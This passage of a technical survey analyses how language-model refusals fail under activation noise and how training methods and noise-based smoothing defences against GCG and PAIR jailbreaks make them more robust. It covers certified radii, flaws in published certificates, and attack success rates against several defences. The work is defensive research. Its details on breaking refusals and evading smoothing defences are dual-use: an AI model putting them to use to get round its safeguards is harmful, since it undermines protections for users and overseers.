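With 3,584 dimensions and a relative dose of 1, σ is 1/√3584, or 1.67%, of the activation's length. The margin would therefore have grown from about 0.6% of that length to 1.9%.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the rates are averages over requests with different margins. Suppose that before training, 72% of requests lay on the boundary, where noise succeeds half the time, and the other 28% were too far from it for noise to succeed. The average would be 0.36. If training left 26% of requests on the boundary and moved the others that far away, the average would be 0.13. The same two rates are therefore possible even if about a quarter of the requests gained no margin.

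The formula also treats each result as coming from a single draw of noise. Gu and colleagues draw new noise at every step, so the formula probably underestimates both margins. Their test cases come from requests that the model had already stopped refusing under noise, which biases the estimates downward too.

### Zeroth-order refinement

Liu and colleagues separate the effect of ordinary safety training from that of training with random perturbations. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data for 100 steps in the usual way. Ten steps of zeroth-order optimization followed, a method that estimates a gradient from the loss alone. With weights θ, loss f and a random direction v, the estimate is

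(f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / 2β × v.

The method shifts the weights slightly in both directions along v, compares the two losses, and moves the weights towards the lower one. On average, this follows the gradient of the loss averaged over random perturbations of size β, so it should favour weights that stay safe when slightly disturbed. Liu and colleagues applied it only to the four layers with the highest scores on their sensitivity measure, which is how much noise or rounding in one layer raises the safety loss.

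The HarmBench classifier gave these compliance rates:

| | Original | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.107 | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 0.203 | 0.153 | 0.137 |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 0.257 | 0.211 | 0.199 |
| Rise caused by noise at α = 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.129 |

At α = 0.10, ordinary training accounts for 4.6 of the 5.8 points gained. But it also lowered the rate without noise by 4.0 points, so the increase caused by noise hardly changed. This makes more plausible the claim by Shahani and colleagues that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection against noise, since a model can comply less often at every noise level and still lose just as many refusals when noise is added. However, the increase shrank from 29 to 20 points when measured with Llama Guard 3, while it went from 18 to 19 points when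 measured with the refusal-phrase check.

The refinement itself lowered the rate of harmful responses by 1.2 percentage points. The rates before and after match 190 and 179 harmful responses out of 900, probably from three noise draws on each of 300 requests. If the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points. Another table in the paper gives a rate of 0.203 for what appears to be the same refined setting, which would shrink the reduction to 0.8 points.

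When every layer was refined, perplexity under noise at α = 0.10 went from 16.7568 to 16.7565, so the model had barely changed, yet its compliance rate fell by 1.4 points. Such a small update probably didn't move the refusal boundary far, and may just have flipped a few borderline replies. But all three compliance measures fell at all four noise levels, which would be surprising if replies flipped either way at random. Ten refinement steps also did better than ten more steps of ordinary training. These comparisons use the same requests, though, and possibly the same noise, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be.

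Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. One refinement step, if small enough, lowers the expected gap between the loss under random weight noise and the loss without it. The theorem assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, which 100 steps are unlikely to achieve. It also covers noise in the weights, so any benefit against activation noise has to come indirectly. (Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, also perturb weights during training, but choose the worst perturbation within a small set of safety-related neurons.)

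The refinement is at least cheap. It added 13% to the training time and needed about a third of the memory of ordinary training.

### Latent adversarial training

Random noise samples the directions around an activation, whereas latent adversarial training looks for the worst one. If the lower layers turn an input x into an activation h(x), and the upper layers g turn that into an output, the training problem is

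minimize over the weights: the largest loss(g(h(x) + δ), y) for any ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the desired output and ε limits the perturbation's length. At each update, a gradient search looks for a damaging δ, and the model then learns to answer correctly despite it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, describe a targeted version in which the search aims for a particular harmful behaviour.

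If the boundary is flat, this training should protect the model very well against random noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise at a dose of 0.75 moves the activation by about 1.17% of its length in a typical direction. If training pushed the boundary out to 5% of that length, noise would have to move the activation 4.3 standard deviations towards it, which happens about once in 100,000 draws. But the whole noise vector is 75% as long as the activation, so if the boundary isn't flat, a model could resist every perturbation up to 5% and still fail at 75%.

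Results from image classifiers are another reason for caution. One of the adversarially trained networks that Ford and colleagues tested handled noise worse than an ordinary network.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained some models with adversarial perturbations and others with random ones of the same length. They compared the models' performance on clean data, their resistance to new kinds of input attack, and how well training removed trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). None of these tests added random noise to the activations. Such a test would show directly whether a model gains more from training against the worst direction or against many random ones.

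*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* suggests that variety in training matters. Targeted training worked better than plain refusal training but left the model fairly vulnerable to steering, because each round exposed it to only one narrow kind of failure. Training on 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as training on the full set.

### Redundant refusal directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* proposes to change how refusal is organised. In each of ten rounds, Coalson and Hong search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model. They then delete that direction, and every direction from earlier rounds, from the activations at all layers and tokens:

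h → h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far. With these deletions in place, they train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts, so it has to find another way to do so. On 4,700 harmless prompts they delete nothing and train the model to stay close to its original behaviour.

Deleting all ten directions from the finished Llama-3-8B model raised compliance from 0% to only 1%. When each round of training instead deleted only the newest direction, the ten directions were not redundant, and deleting them all raised compliance to 97%. Only the first five directions of the fail-closed model were noticeably active on harmful prompts.

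Across five models and six kinds of prompt attack, the average attack success rate was 1.6% for the fail-closed models and 2.1% for models trained with latent adversarial training. That difference could be chance (p = 0.051). The fail-closed models answered more harmless requests (88.5% compared with 77.6%), and each of their training updates took less than a fifth of the computation.

Deleting a refusal direction shows the differences between the methods more clearly. The table shows compliance rates averaged over directions found from mean activations and directions found by gradient search. "Recovery examples" are harmful openings followed by a refusal, and they teach a model to refuse beyond the first few tokens.

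| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 65.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Latent adversarial | 5.0% | 37.5% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
| Fail-closed | 0.8% | 8.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The attack alters activations, yet training on recovery examples protected three of the four models better than latent adversarial training did. Extending refusal training to later tokens can therefore make refusal more robust to at least one internal disturbance, even if it doesn't help against Gaussian noise.

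None of these tests adds random noise to a fail-closed model, but redundancy could help a great deal against such noise. Suppose a model refuses whenever any one of k perpendicular components is above its threshold, and noise alone pushes each component below its threshold 4.6% of the time. Noise would push two below at once in 0.2% of draws, and three in 0.01%. The margin would grow much more slowly, by a factor of √k, because the smallest change that produces compliance must now push all k components below their thresholds. With five components, a margin of 2.0% of the activation's length would grow to 4.5%.

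That calculation assumes that noise breaks refusals through the directions that training made redundant. If the noise acts through request-specific directions instead, extra copies of the shared signal may not help much. Normalization is also a problem, because it weakens all the components together when the noise vector is long.

Redundancy in the activations also doesn't fix shallow alignment. Coalson and Hong started the models' replies with 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer. Fail-closed training lowered average compliance across the five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B, with its ten redundant directions, still complied 83.5–87.5% of the time.

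## Noise as a defence: smoothing prompts and embeddings

Training can make refusals hold up better under noise. A defender can also add noise while the model is in use, to disrupt prompts engineered to get past its refusals. The defender usually runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority result, as Cohen and colleagues did with noisy images. Because a prompt is made of separate tokens, most of these defences replace or hide pieces of text instead of adding Gaussian noise.

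### Voting over altered prompts

Many engineered prompts are a harmful request followed by apparent gibberish. A search program called GCG produces these strings, adjusting them piece by piece until the model complies. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, found that GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but that changing a random tenth of the string's characters cut its success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change.

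SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, changes q% of the characters in each, and collects a response to every copy. A judge labels each response as harmful compliance or not, and SmoothLLM returns a response from the majority group. With more than six copies and randomly swapped characters, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewords the request in ordinary prose, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also lowered accuracy on harmless questions. With q = 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

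SmoothLLM comes with a guarantee, which rests on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call k-instability: the attack fails exactly when k or more characters of its string have changed. If α is the probability that a random copy changes that many, then the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Suppose a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If k = 8, α is a little under 0.8, and ten copies raise the chance of success to about 99%.

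The calculation is correct, but it assumes k-instability, which is a property of the attack, and the attacker chooses the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and concluded that it "rarely holds in practice". The success rate decays gradually as more characters change. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never reaches zero. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. In their worked case, k is 6 and ε is 0.05, which makes α at least about 0.93. By the formula, even two copies would stop the attack more than 95% of the time.

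That figure is too optimistic, because ε comes from a success rate averaged over many prompts, while the formula requires the rate for the particular attack prompt. Suppose 5% of attack prompts still work after every alteration and the rest stop working after any alteration. The average success rate is 5%, but the vote fails on the same 5% of prompts however many copies it uses. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

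### A certificate for a harmfulness detector

A certificate in the stricter sense covers every prompt within some distance of a given one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove one in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* for a harmfulness detector, a language model instructed to classify prompts. The certificate doesn't cover the chat model's own refusal. They make noisy copies of the prompt by masking each token, or replacing it with a random one, with probability β. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if the detector's average score over the copies reaches a threshold τ.

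Suppose the average score on a harmful prompt is p, and an attacker then substitutes d tokens. With masking, the new score is at least

p − (1 − βᵈ).

With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all d substituted tokens, and the copy could equally have come from the original prompt. Every other copy contains at least one substituted token, and the proof assumes the detector misses all of those copies.

In the main experiment, β is 0.1 and τ is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement as the noise, the average certified radius on 50 harmful requests was 2.02 tokens. It was 1.54 with Llama-3-8B and 1.02 with Vicuna-7B. The certificate covers only substitutions, not the insertion or deletion of even one token.

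When Chen and colleagues raised τ to the more ordinary values of 0.1 or 0.5, the mean certified radius fell to zero across the six configurations they checked. For masking with β = 0.1, the formula makes this unavoidable, even with a better detector. After one substitution the guaranteed score is p − 0.9, which reaches 0.1 only if p is exactly 1, and no finite sample can establish that.

The tiny threshold is expensive to use. Telling whether one copy in 22,000 looks harmful takes tens of thousands of detector runs per prompt, and a harmless prompt gets blocked if the detector misfires that rarely. Chen and colleagues calibrated τ on harmless prompts, but they caution that this doesn't estimate the false-alarm rate in general. (The value equals ln 100 ÷ 100,000, the 99% upper confidence limit after 100,000 copies without an alarm, which may be where it comes from.)

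A radius of 2 is still close to the maximum for short requests, because substituting enough words makes a harmful request harmless, and a correct detector should then stop flagging it. By the researchers' own annotation, this limit averages 2.12 tokens. When they lengthened the prompts by repeating each request five times, the annotated limit rose to 14.60, but the masking certificate for Llama-3-8B reached only 3.88. The formula caps the certificate at 4, because 0.1⁵ is below the threshold. Raising β to 0.25 increased the radius to 6.84, but more noise also erases more of the evidence that a request is harmful.

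The radius becomes meaningless when the noise is at its maximum. In a variant that smooths only the part of the prompt after the first ten tokens, the radius becomes infinite at β = 1. The noise then erases that whole part, so the detector can't react to anything an attacker writes there, including words that change the request's meaning.

Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences with 20-token strings optimized against the complete defended system. Defences without randomness kept refusing at most 2% of the time, while randomized ones kept refusing 62–88% of the time. They warn that the second result may overstate the protection, because randomness can make working strings harder to find without eliminating them. SmoothLLM, which had held GCG's success rate below 1% in the original tests, let through 32–38% of these attacks. Nobody knows how many successful attacks exist between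 the two or so substitutions that the certificate covers and the 20 tokens that this attack used.

### A certificate for a refuse-or-comply vote

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to certifying refusal itself. The method fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct to recognise harmful requests from a random subset of the user's tokens, with the rest hidden from attention. The system prompt and chat template stay visible. The model labels 100,000 such subsets "refuse" or "comply", and the majority label is the decision. The certificate covers this label, not the text of a reply, and its guarantee is measured by the number of edits to the user's tokens.

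The proof depends on how often a subset misses every edited token. Suppose the user's message has 50 tokens, the defence keeps 10, and the attacker has edited 2. The first edited token stays hidden with probability 40/50, and the second then stays hidden with probability 39/49, so the chance of avoiding both is

ρ = 40/50 × 39/49 ≈ 0.64.

In those 64% of cases, the model receives the same input as it would have without the edits. In the other 36%, at worst, every "refuse" becomes "comply". If a share p of the original subsets led to "refuse", at least p − 0.36 still do, so a majority for "refuse" is guaranteed only if p is above 0.86.

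The proof requires the margin between the two labels, p − (1 − p), to exceed 2(1 − ρ). The theorem and the algorithm instead require it to exceed 1 − 2ρ, which is much weaker. In the example, 1 − 2ρ is −0.27, so any majority would pass. A 60% majority would count as certified even though the two edits could cut it to 24%. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which certifies sentiment, news and mathematics tasks with a related method, gives the condition with the factor of two, as the proof does.

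The corrected condition requires ρ to be above one half, because p can't exceed 1. A single edited token stays hidden only as often as the defence hides tokens, so a defence that keeps half the tokens or more can't certify even one edit. The table compares the largest number of edits the corrected condition could certify with the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report. It also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU.

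| Tokens kept | Most edits certifiable | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, and at that setting they report an average radius of 14.6 under GCG attack. Even the weaker condition allows at most seven edits there with 100,000 unanimous samples, so something else must be wrong as well.

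Their attack results don't depend on the theorem. At 70%, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is good evidence that the defence works against GCG but doesn't guarantee that it stops other attacks. The settings that can certify robustness to several edits leave the model little of the prompt to read, and at 10% its MMLU accuracy is not far above chance. A defender could use sparse copies only for the vote and answer accepted requests from the full prompt. The main drawback would then be false refusals, which MMLU doesn't measure.

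### A guarantee about the vote alone

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, take a vote over the chat model's own replies. They randomly damage each copy of the prompt and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, so the model receives readable text. On Vicuna, the best version of the defence cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 95% to 0% and of PAIR from 98% to 20%. PAIR succeeded 22% of the time when it could adapt to the defence. Instruction-following accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.7% with this defence and was 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

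The guarantee is about sampling. If one altered copy draws a refusal with probability α, then the vote over N copies ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation shows that an α of about 0.70 is enough. The bound that Lin and colleagues call tight requires at least 0.887.

Unlike the two token-edit certificates, this one has no radius. It applies to one fixed prompt with a known α and doesn't limit how far α can drop when an attacker rewrites the prompt. The PAIR prompts that still got through presumably had a low α. For such prompts, voting makes refusal less likely. If α is 0.3, the model refuses a single copy 30% of the time, but a vote over ten copies ends in refusal only 15% of the time.

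Lin and colleagues relate α to q, the share of the prompt that they damage, with the inequality α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq. This is another assumption about the attack, much like k-instability. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it can't guarantee that α rises.

### Noise on the embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) proposes RESTA, the defence most similar to the activation experiments. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds independent noise to the user's tokens in each. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by a vote across the copies, then writes the rest from the clean embeddings. The attack string is intact again after token 20, but a refusal that has begun usually continues because alignment is shallow.

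Hase and colleagues tried isotropic Gaussian noise and several alternatives, including noise that changes only the length of each embedding. The table gives results for this length-only noise on Vicuna-13B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval measures how often the model follows checkable instructions.

| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
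|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 66% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | not given | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | not given | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA reduces usefulness less than SmoothLLM does for similar protection, though the loss on IFEval is large at σ = 1.0. It was less effective against an attack that combines random search with a hand-written template, reducing the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 96% to 44%.

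The values of σ aren't comparable between kinds of noise. Isotropic noise stopped GCG at σ = 0.04, but over Vicuna-13B's 5,120 dimensions that is a vector about 2.9 long. Noise along the embedding's own direction stopped it at a typical length of 1.2. This second result is a little odd, because normalization removes changes in length before the embedding reaches the first attention block. The noise may work by changing the embedding's size relative to what later layers add to the residual stream, or by being large enough to reverse the direction of some embeddings.

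RESTA has no certificate, and ten votes would be too few for a useful one. Even if all ten agreed, Cohen and colleagues' lower confidence bound would be 0.501, which gives a certified radius of almost zero.

### Why noise helps here and harms elsewhere

Adding noise to prompts and embeddings makes models refuse requests they had answered, the opposite of what noise on activations does. Part of the explanation is that the experiments started from different compliance rates. Korznikov and colleagues used plain requests that the models always refused, so noise could only raise compliance. Hase and colleagues used attack prompts that nearly always succeeded on Vicuna, so noise could hardly raise compliance further.

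The starting point can't account for a fall from 94% to 2%. If a single flat boundary separated compliance from refusal, a noisy copy would keep its original outcome more than half the time, and a vote among copies would usually preserve the jailbreak. GCG's prompts must instead lie in small regions where the model complies, with refusal in most directions around them. We'd expect this from a search that stops once it finds a string that works and never checks whether nearby strings work too. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose and don't depend on exact wording, which would explain why 30% of them still work under noise that stops nearly all of GCG's.

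Most noisy copies of a plain harmful request also lead to refusal, so the two sets of results are compatible. The activation experiments count the exceptions, while the defences discard them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random vector broke 4.6% of refusals. If every request had a 4.6% chance of compliance per draw, a majority vote over ten independent draws would comply about twice in a million votes. Gu and colleagues instead count a request as broken if any layer breaks it, which raises the success rate. A 10% success rate per run becomes 95% over 28 layers, but only about 0.015% in a majority vote of ten.

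Voting protects a refusal only if noise breaks it less than half the time. Gu and colleagues measured average success rates of 41–65% for noise at the worst layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so noise there probably breaks some refusals more than half the time. In those cases, voting would make the model more likely to comply.

Where the noise is added probably matters too. RESTA adds it only to the embeddings of the user's tokens, not to the system prompt or the reply. All the layers above can still correct the disturbance, as they seem to do in GPT-2 Large. Korznikov and colleagues add their vector at a higher layer, and it also reaches the reply.

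A smaller dose of noise doesn't seem to explain the protection. Hase and colleagues don't report the lengths of the embeddings, so we can't calculate the relative dose c. But RESTA at σ = 1.0 lowered Vicuna's IFEval score by about 40%, while the vectors that broke refusals in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its MMLU score by less than 1%. These are different tests on different models, but the protective noise looks more disruptive.

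Hase and colleagues tested attack prompts and harmless tasks, but not plain harmful requests, so RESTA might break some refusals of those requests. A direct comparison would add the same noise at the embeddings and at a middle layer, for both plain harmful requests and attack prompts, and report results for single draws and majority votes. If the explanation here is right, single draws at either place would break a few refusals of plain requests and stop most GCG attacks, and voting would restore most of the broken refusals.

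## Defining a certified radius for hidden activations

A vote over noisy runs can restore the occasional broken refusal, and it can also give a certified radius for hidden activations. The radius comes from the same theorem as Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images, which is about this kind of vote. Its usefulness depends on how large it is and on who or what could shift an activation by less than that.

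### From a layer to a certificate

*The Rogue Scalpel* adds one vector v to the activation of every ordinary token at a chosen layer. For a fixed harmful request, let F(v) be the judge's label, "refuse" or "comply", for the reply the model writes with v added. F combines the layers above the chosen one, the decoding and the judge into a function of the d components of v. F(0) is the label for the undisturbed model.

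The smoothed classifier is then

G(v) = the label that F returns most often for v + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose F returns "refuse" for a share p of the draws around v = 0, with p above one half. Then, by the smoothing theorem, G(δ) is "refuse" for every shift δ shorter than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The theorem holds for any F. The refusal boundary can be irregular or disconnected, and F can even be random, so the theorem also covers a model that samples its tokens. The noise, however, must be Gaussian, with a σ fixed in advance. Korznikov and colleagues instead rescaled their vectors to an exact length, though the difference is slight in 4,096 dimensions, where a Gaussian vector's length varies by only about 1%. Gu and colleagues match their noise to each activation, which would break the proof because a shift in the activation would also change the noise.

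Seferis and colleagues have built the closest working example, for models that read images as well as text. They add noise to copies of an image, have LLaVA 1.6 answer a harmful request once per noisy copy, and use a second model, Gemma 2, to label each answer harmful or harmless. Applying this method to a hidden activation changes only where the noise is added.

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to G, the noisy voting system. As with the small ball of errors near an image, a shift of a tenth of a percent could make the original model stop refusing while the vote stays at "refuse". An operator who wants the protection has to run the vote on every request and refuse whenever "refuse" wins, regardless of what the undisturbed model would have written.

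The guarantee also applies to only one request and one layer. A disturbance that enters below the chosen layer is measured by its size at that layer, since everything above depends only on the activations there. A disturbance that enters above the layer changes F, so the certificate no longer applies. Because v is the same at every token, the certificate covers only shifts that are the same at every token, such as those from a steering vector.

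A system that refuses every request has an unlimited certified radius, so certified radii on harmful requests mean little unless we also know what share of harmless requests the same voting system still answers.

### 46 failures in 1,000 draws

Suppose we test one harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 Gaussian vectors at a relative dose of 0.75, and 46 of them make the model comply. This matches the average rate Korznikov and colleagues found for this model at this dose. Here, σ is 1.17% of the activation's length.

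The observed share of refusals is 0.954. The exact binomial lower bound on p, at the 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues use, is 0.930. Φ⁻¹(0.930) is 1.47, so

R = 1.47 × 1.17% ≈ 1.7% of the activation's length.

If we knew that p was 0.954, R would be 2.0%, the same margin that a flat boundary implies. With 100,000 draws and the same share of failures, R would be 1.95%.

Other requests would give different radii. The table uses the same dose and number of draws. Korznikov and colleagues found the rate of 1 failure in 1,000 for requests about sexual content and the rate of 130 in 1,000 for requests about fraud.

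| Failures in 1,000 draws | Lower bound on p | R ÷ σ | R as a share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 2.46 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.991 | 2.36 | 2.8% |
| 46 | 0.930 | 1.47 | 1.7% |
| 130 | 0.834 | 0.97 | 1.1% |

More noise might enlarge the radius, but only slightly. If the boundary is flat, R equals the margin at any σ, apart from sampling error. At a dose of 2.0, where 18% of vectors broke the one request tested, 1,000 draws would certify a radius of 2.4%. The voting system would then run on activations that keep less than half their original signal, and its answers to harmless questions would probably get much worse.

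### R beside ordinary disturbances

The noise vector in this example is 43 times as long as the certified radius R, which is normal for smoothing in high dimensions and isn't a defect in itself. The size of R relative to the shifts an activation undergoes in use matters more.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how typing errors move the activations of three chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They report angles, because the errors hardly change an activation's length. An angle θ converts into a shift of

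2 sin(θ/2) × the activation's length,

so an R of 1.7% corresponds to a turn of about one degree. At the mistyped token itself, a wrong letter turned the activation by 43–56° on average, depending on the model and layer. The effect then faded quickly, and ten tokens later it was below 15% of its original size.

The table converts their angles at the end of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, and includes two other disturbances for comparison.

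| Disturbance | Shift as a share of the activation's length | Multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space, ten tokens earlier | 5.9% | 3 |
| Wrong letter, ten tokens earlier | 8.2% | 5 |
| Question mark replaced by a full stop, one token earlier | 14% | 8 |
| Weights rounded to four bits (Qwen3-32B) | 15–25% | 9–14 |
| Question mark replaced by a slash, one token earlier | 46% | 26 |
| An unrelated prompt | 59% | 34 |
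| Wrong letter, at the mistyped token | 73–94% | 42–54 |

The last row covers several depths in all three models. The other measurements come from the last layers, while the example adds noise about a third of the way up, so the multiples are rough. Even so, the shift caused by a missing space would fit inside R only if it were less than a third as large at the lower layer.

Most of these large shifts are harmless. David and colleagues compared replies to clean and mistyped prompts, and a judge found that the model understood the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs. Among 294 pairs with a harmful request, 15 changed from refusal to compliance, mostly when every second word contained a typo. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a shift will break a refusal. A shift eight times as long as R can leave the refusal intact, while a different shift only slightly longer than R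 might break it.

For paraphrases, only a ranking of distances is available. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compared each query with a paraphrase and with a query that used nearly the same words but was about something else. The paraphrase was clearly closer to the original in hidden space. A paraphrase changes more tokens than a typo, so it presumably shifts the activation by more than 6% but less than an unrelated prompt.

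Deliberate pushes along the refusal direction are also longer than R. The push Joad and colleagues used was probably well over 4% of the activation's length.

### Why rounding is a special case

The figure for four-bit weights comes from *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026), which compared a full-precision model with its rounded version on the same text. The final activations differed by 15–25% of their length, and nearly all of that difference was rotation, yet average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points.

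The difference would be much larger if the layers didn't correct it. When a layer receives a disturbed activation, its output tends to change in the opposite direction and cancel part of the disturbance. Removing this cancellation in the middle layers roughly tripled the final error. Models with random weights hardly show the effect, so it must develop in training. A certificate at a middle layer includes any such correction because the upper layers are part of F.

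But rounding the weights also changes the upper layers, and therefore F. A certificate computed for the full-precision model therefore doesn't apply to the rounded one, even if the activations at the chosen layer shift only slightly. The developer would have to repeat the 1,000 draws on the rounded model.

The failure rate under Gaussian noise also can't be used to estimate the failure rate under rounding. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounded the residual stream at one block and compared the result with Gaussian noise of the same size. At three bits, rounding cut the score on an induction test, which involves continuing a repeated pattern, to 0.001, while the matched noise left it at 0.681. Noise did more damage than rounding to stored knowledge. In Llama-3.2-3B, it made the model miss more than twice as many of the questions that the full-precision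 model could answer. A certificate avoids this problem within radius R because it covers every shift there, whatever its shape, but a three-bit rounding error is probably larger than R.

### Separate noise at every token

Typos and rounding errors shift each token differently, so the repeated-vector certificate doesn't cover them at any size. The remedy is to add independent noise at each of T tokens and apply the theorem to all Td numbers at once. R then limits the total length of the shifts,

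√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²).

If the activations at 100 tokens all shift by the same length, the total shift is ten times as long as the shift at each token. With 1,000 draws, R can't exceed 2.46σ even for a request that never fails, so the shift at each token can be at most 0.25σ, or 0.29% of the activation's length at the σ used above. If only one token's activation shifts, it can shift by the full R, up to 2.9% of its length.

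Independent noise partly cancels when attention averages over tokens, so a model might tolerate a larger σ than it does when the same noise vector is added at every token. Restoring the old allowance per token would require a σ about ten times as large. The noise at each token would then be 7.5 times as long as the activation, and normalization would shrink the original signal to 13% of its size.

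The length of a reply isn't known in advance, but the operator can set a maximum and treat the noise at every possible position as one long vector. The theorem then covers any shift fixed before the reply begins. In this simple form, it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each new shift after seeing the reply so far. Longer replies also lower p, because the noise at each additional token can break the refusal.

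### When the judge is wrong

One way to handle the judge's errors is to count the judge as part of F. The certificate is then exact, but it applies to the judge's label. Korznikov and colleagues count gibberish as "refuse", so under their rule the certificate would guarantee that the system's majority label stays in a category that covers both refusals and incoherent text.

Seferis and colleagues aim for a statement about the replies themselves. If the judge mislabels a share ε of replies, equally often in each direction, and q is the lower bound computed from its labels, they show that the corrected bound is

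p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.930 and ε = 0.05, the correction raises p to 0.978 and increases R from 1.7% to 2.4% of the activation's length. But a judge that mislabels 5% of refusals would flag about 50 in 1,000 on average even if the model never complied, so all 46 flags here could be the judge's mistakes.

They also prove that the uncorrected bound is safe to use when ε is unknown, provided that it is below one half. This result also depends on the symmetry. If the judge never flagged a refusal but missed 30% of harmful replies, a flagged rate of up to 7.0% would mean a harmful rate of up to 10.0%, which would lower p to 0.90 and R to 1.5%. Korznikov and colleagues had people check only the flagged replies, so the miss rate is unknown.

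### Cost

Certifying a request takes many replies, but generating them is feasible. On four A100 GPUs, Seferis and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds for 100 noisy replies and about 38 seconds for 1,000. At that speed, generating 1,000 replies to each of 100 requests, or 100,000 in total, would take about an hour. Korznikov and colleagues have already generated that many per model for another purpose.

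Using fewer draws shrinks the certified radius more than Seferis and colleagues' summary suggests. In their experiments, 100 draws certified only about half the radius that 10,000 did. But certification happens once per request, while the vote has to run whenever somebody uses the system. A vote of ten means writing ten replies to every message, even though most messages are harmless.

### Exact distances to a probe's boundary

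If the boundary is known to be a hyperplane, we can compute an activation's distance to it directly, without noise or sampling. For example, a linear probe is a detector that computes a score w·h from the activation h, where w has length 1, and flags h if the score is at least a threshold b. The distance from h to the probe's boundary is exactly |b − w·h|.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance in AEGIS, a system for detecting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. AEGIS puts a probe at each of several layers and raises an alarm if at least k probes flag the input. The guarantee applies to harmless inputs. A false alarm requires k probes to flip, so AEGIS's radius is the k-th smallest of the probes' distances.

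The paper calls this radius exact, but when the same vector is added at every layer, the radius is only a lower bound. For two probes with perpendicular normals, each at distance 1, the shortest vector that flips both has length √2, while the formula gives 1. More seriously, a real disturbance enters at one layer and changes as it passes through later ones. If it grows, it can cross the boundaries of later probes even though it started out shorter than the radius.

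The same calculation would give a radius within which a harmful request stays flagged. If n probes flag the request, an attacker has to stop n − k + 1 of them from flagging it, so the radius is the (n − k + 1)-th smallest distance among those n.

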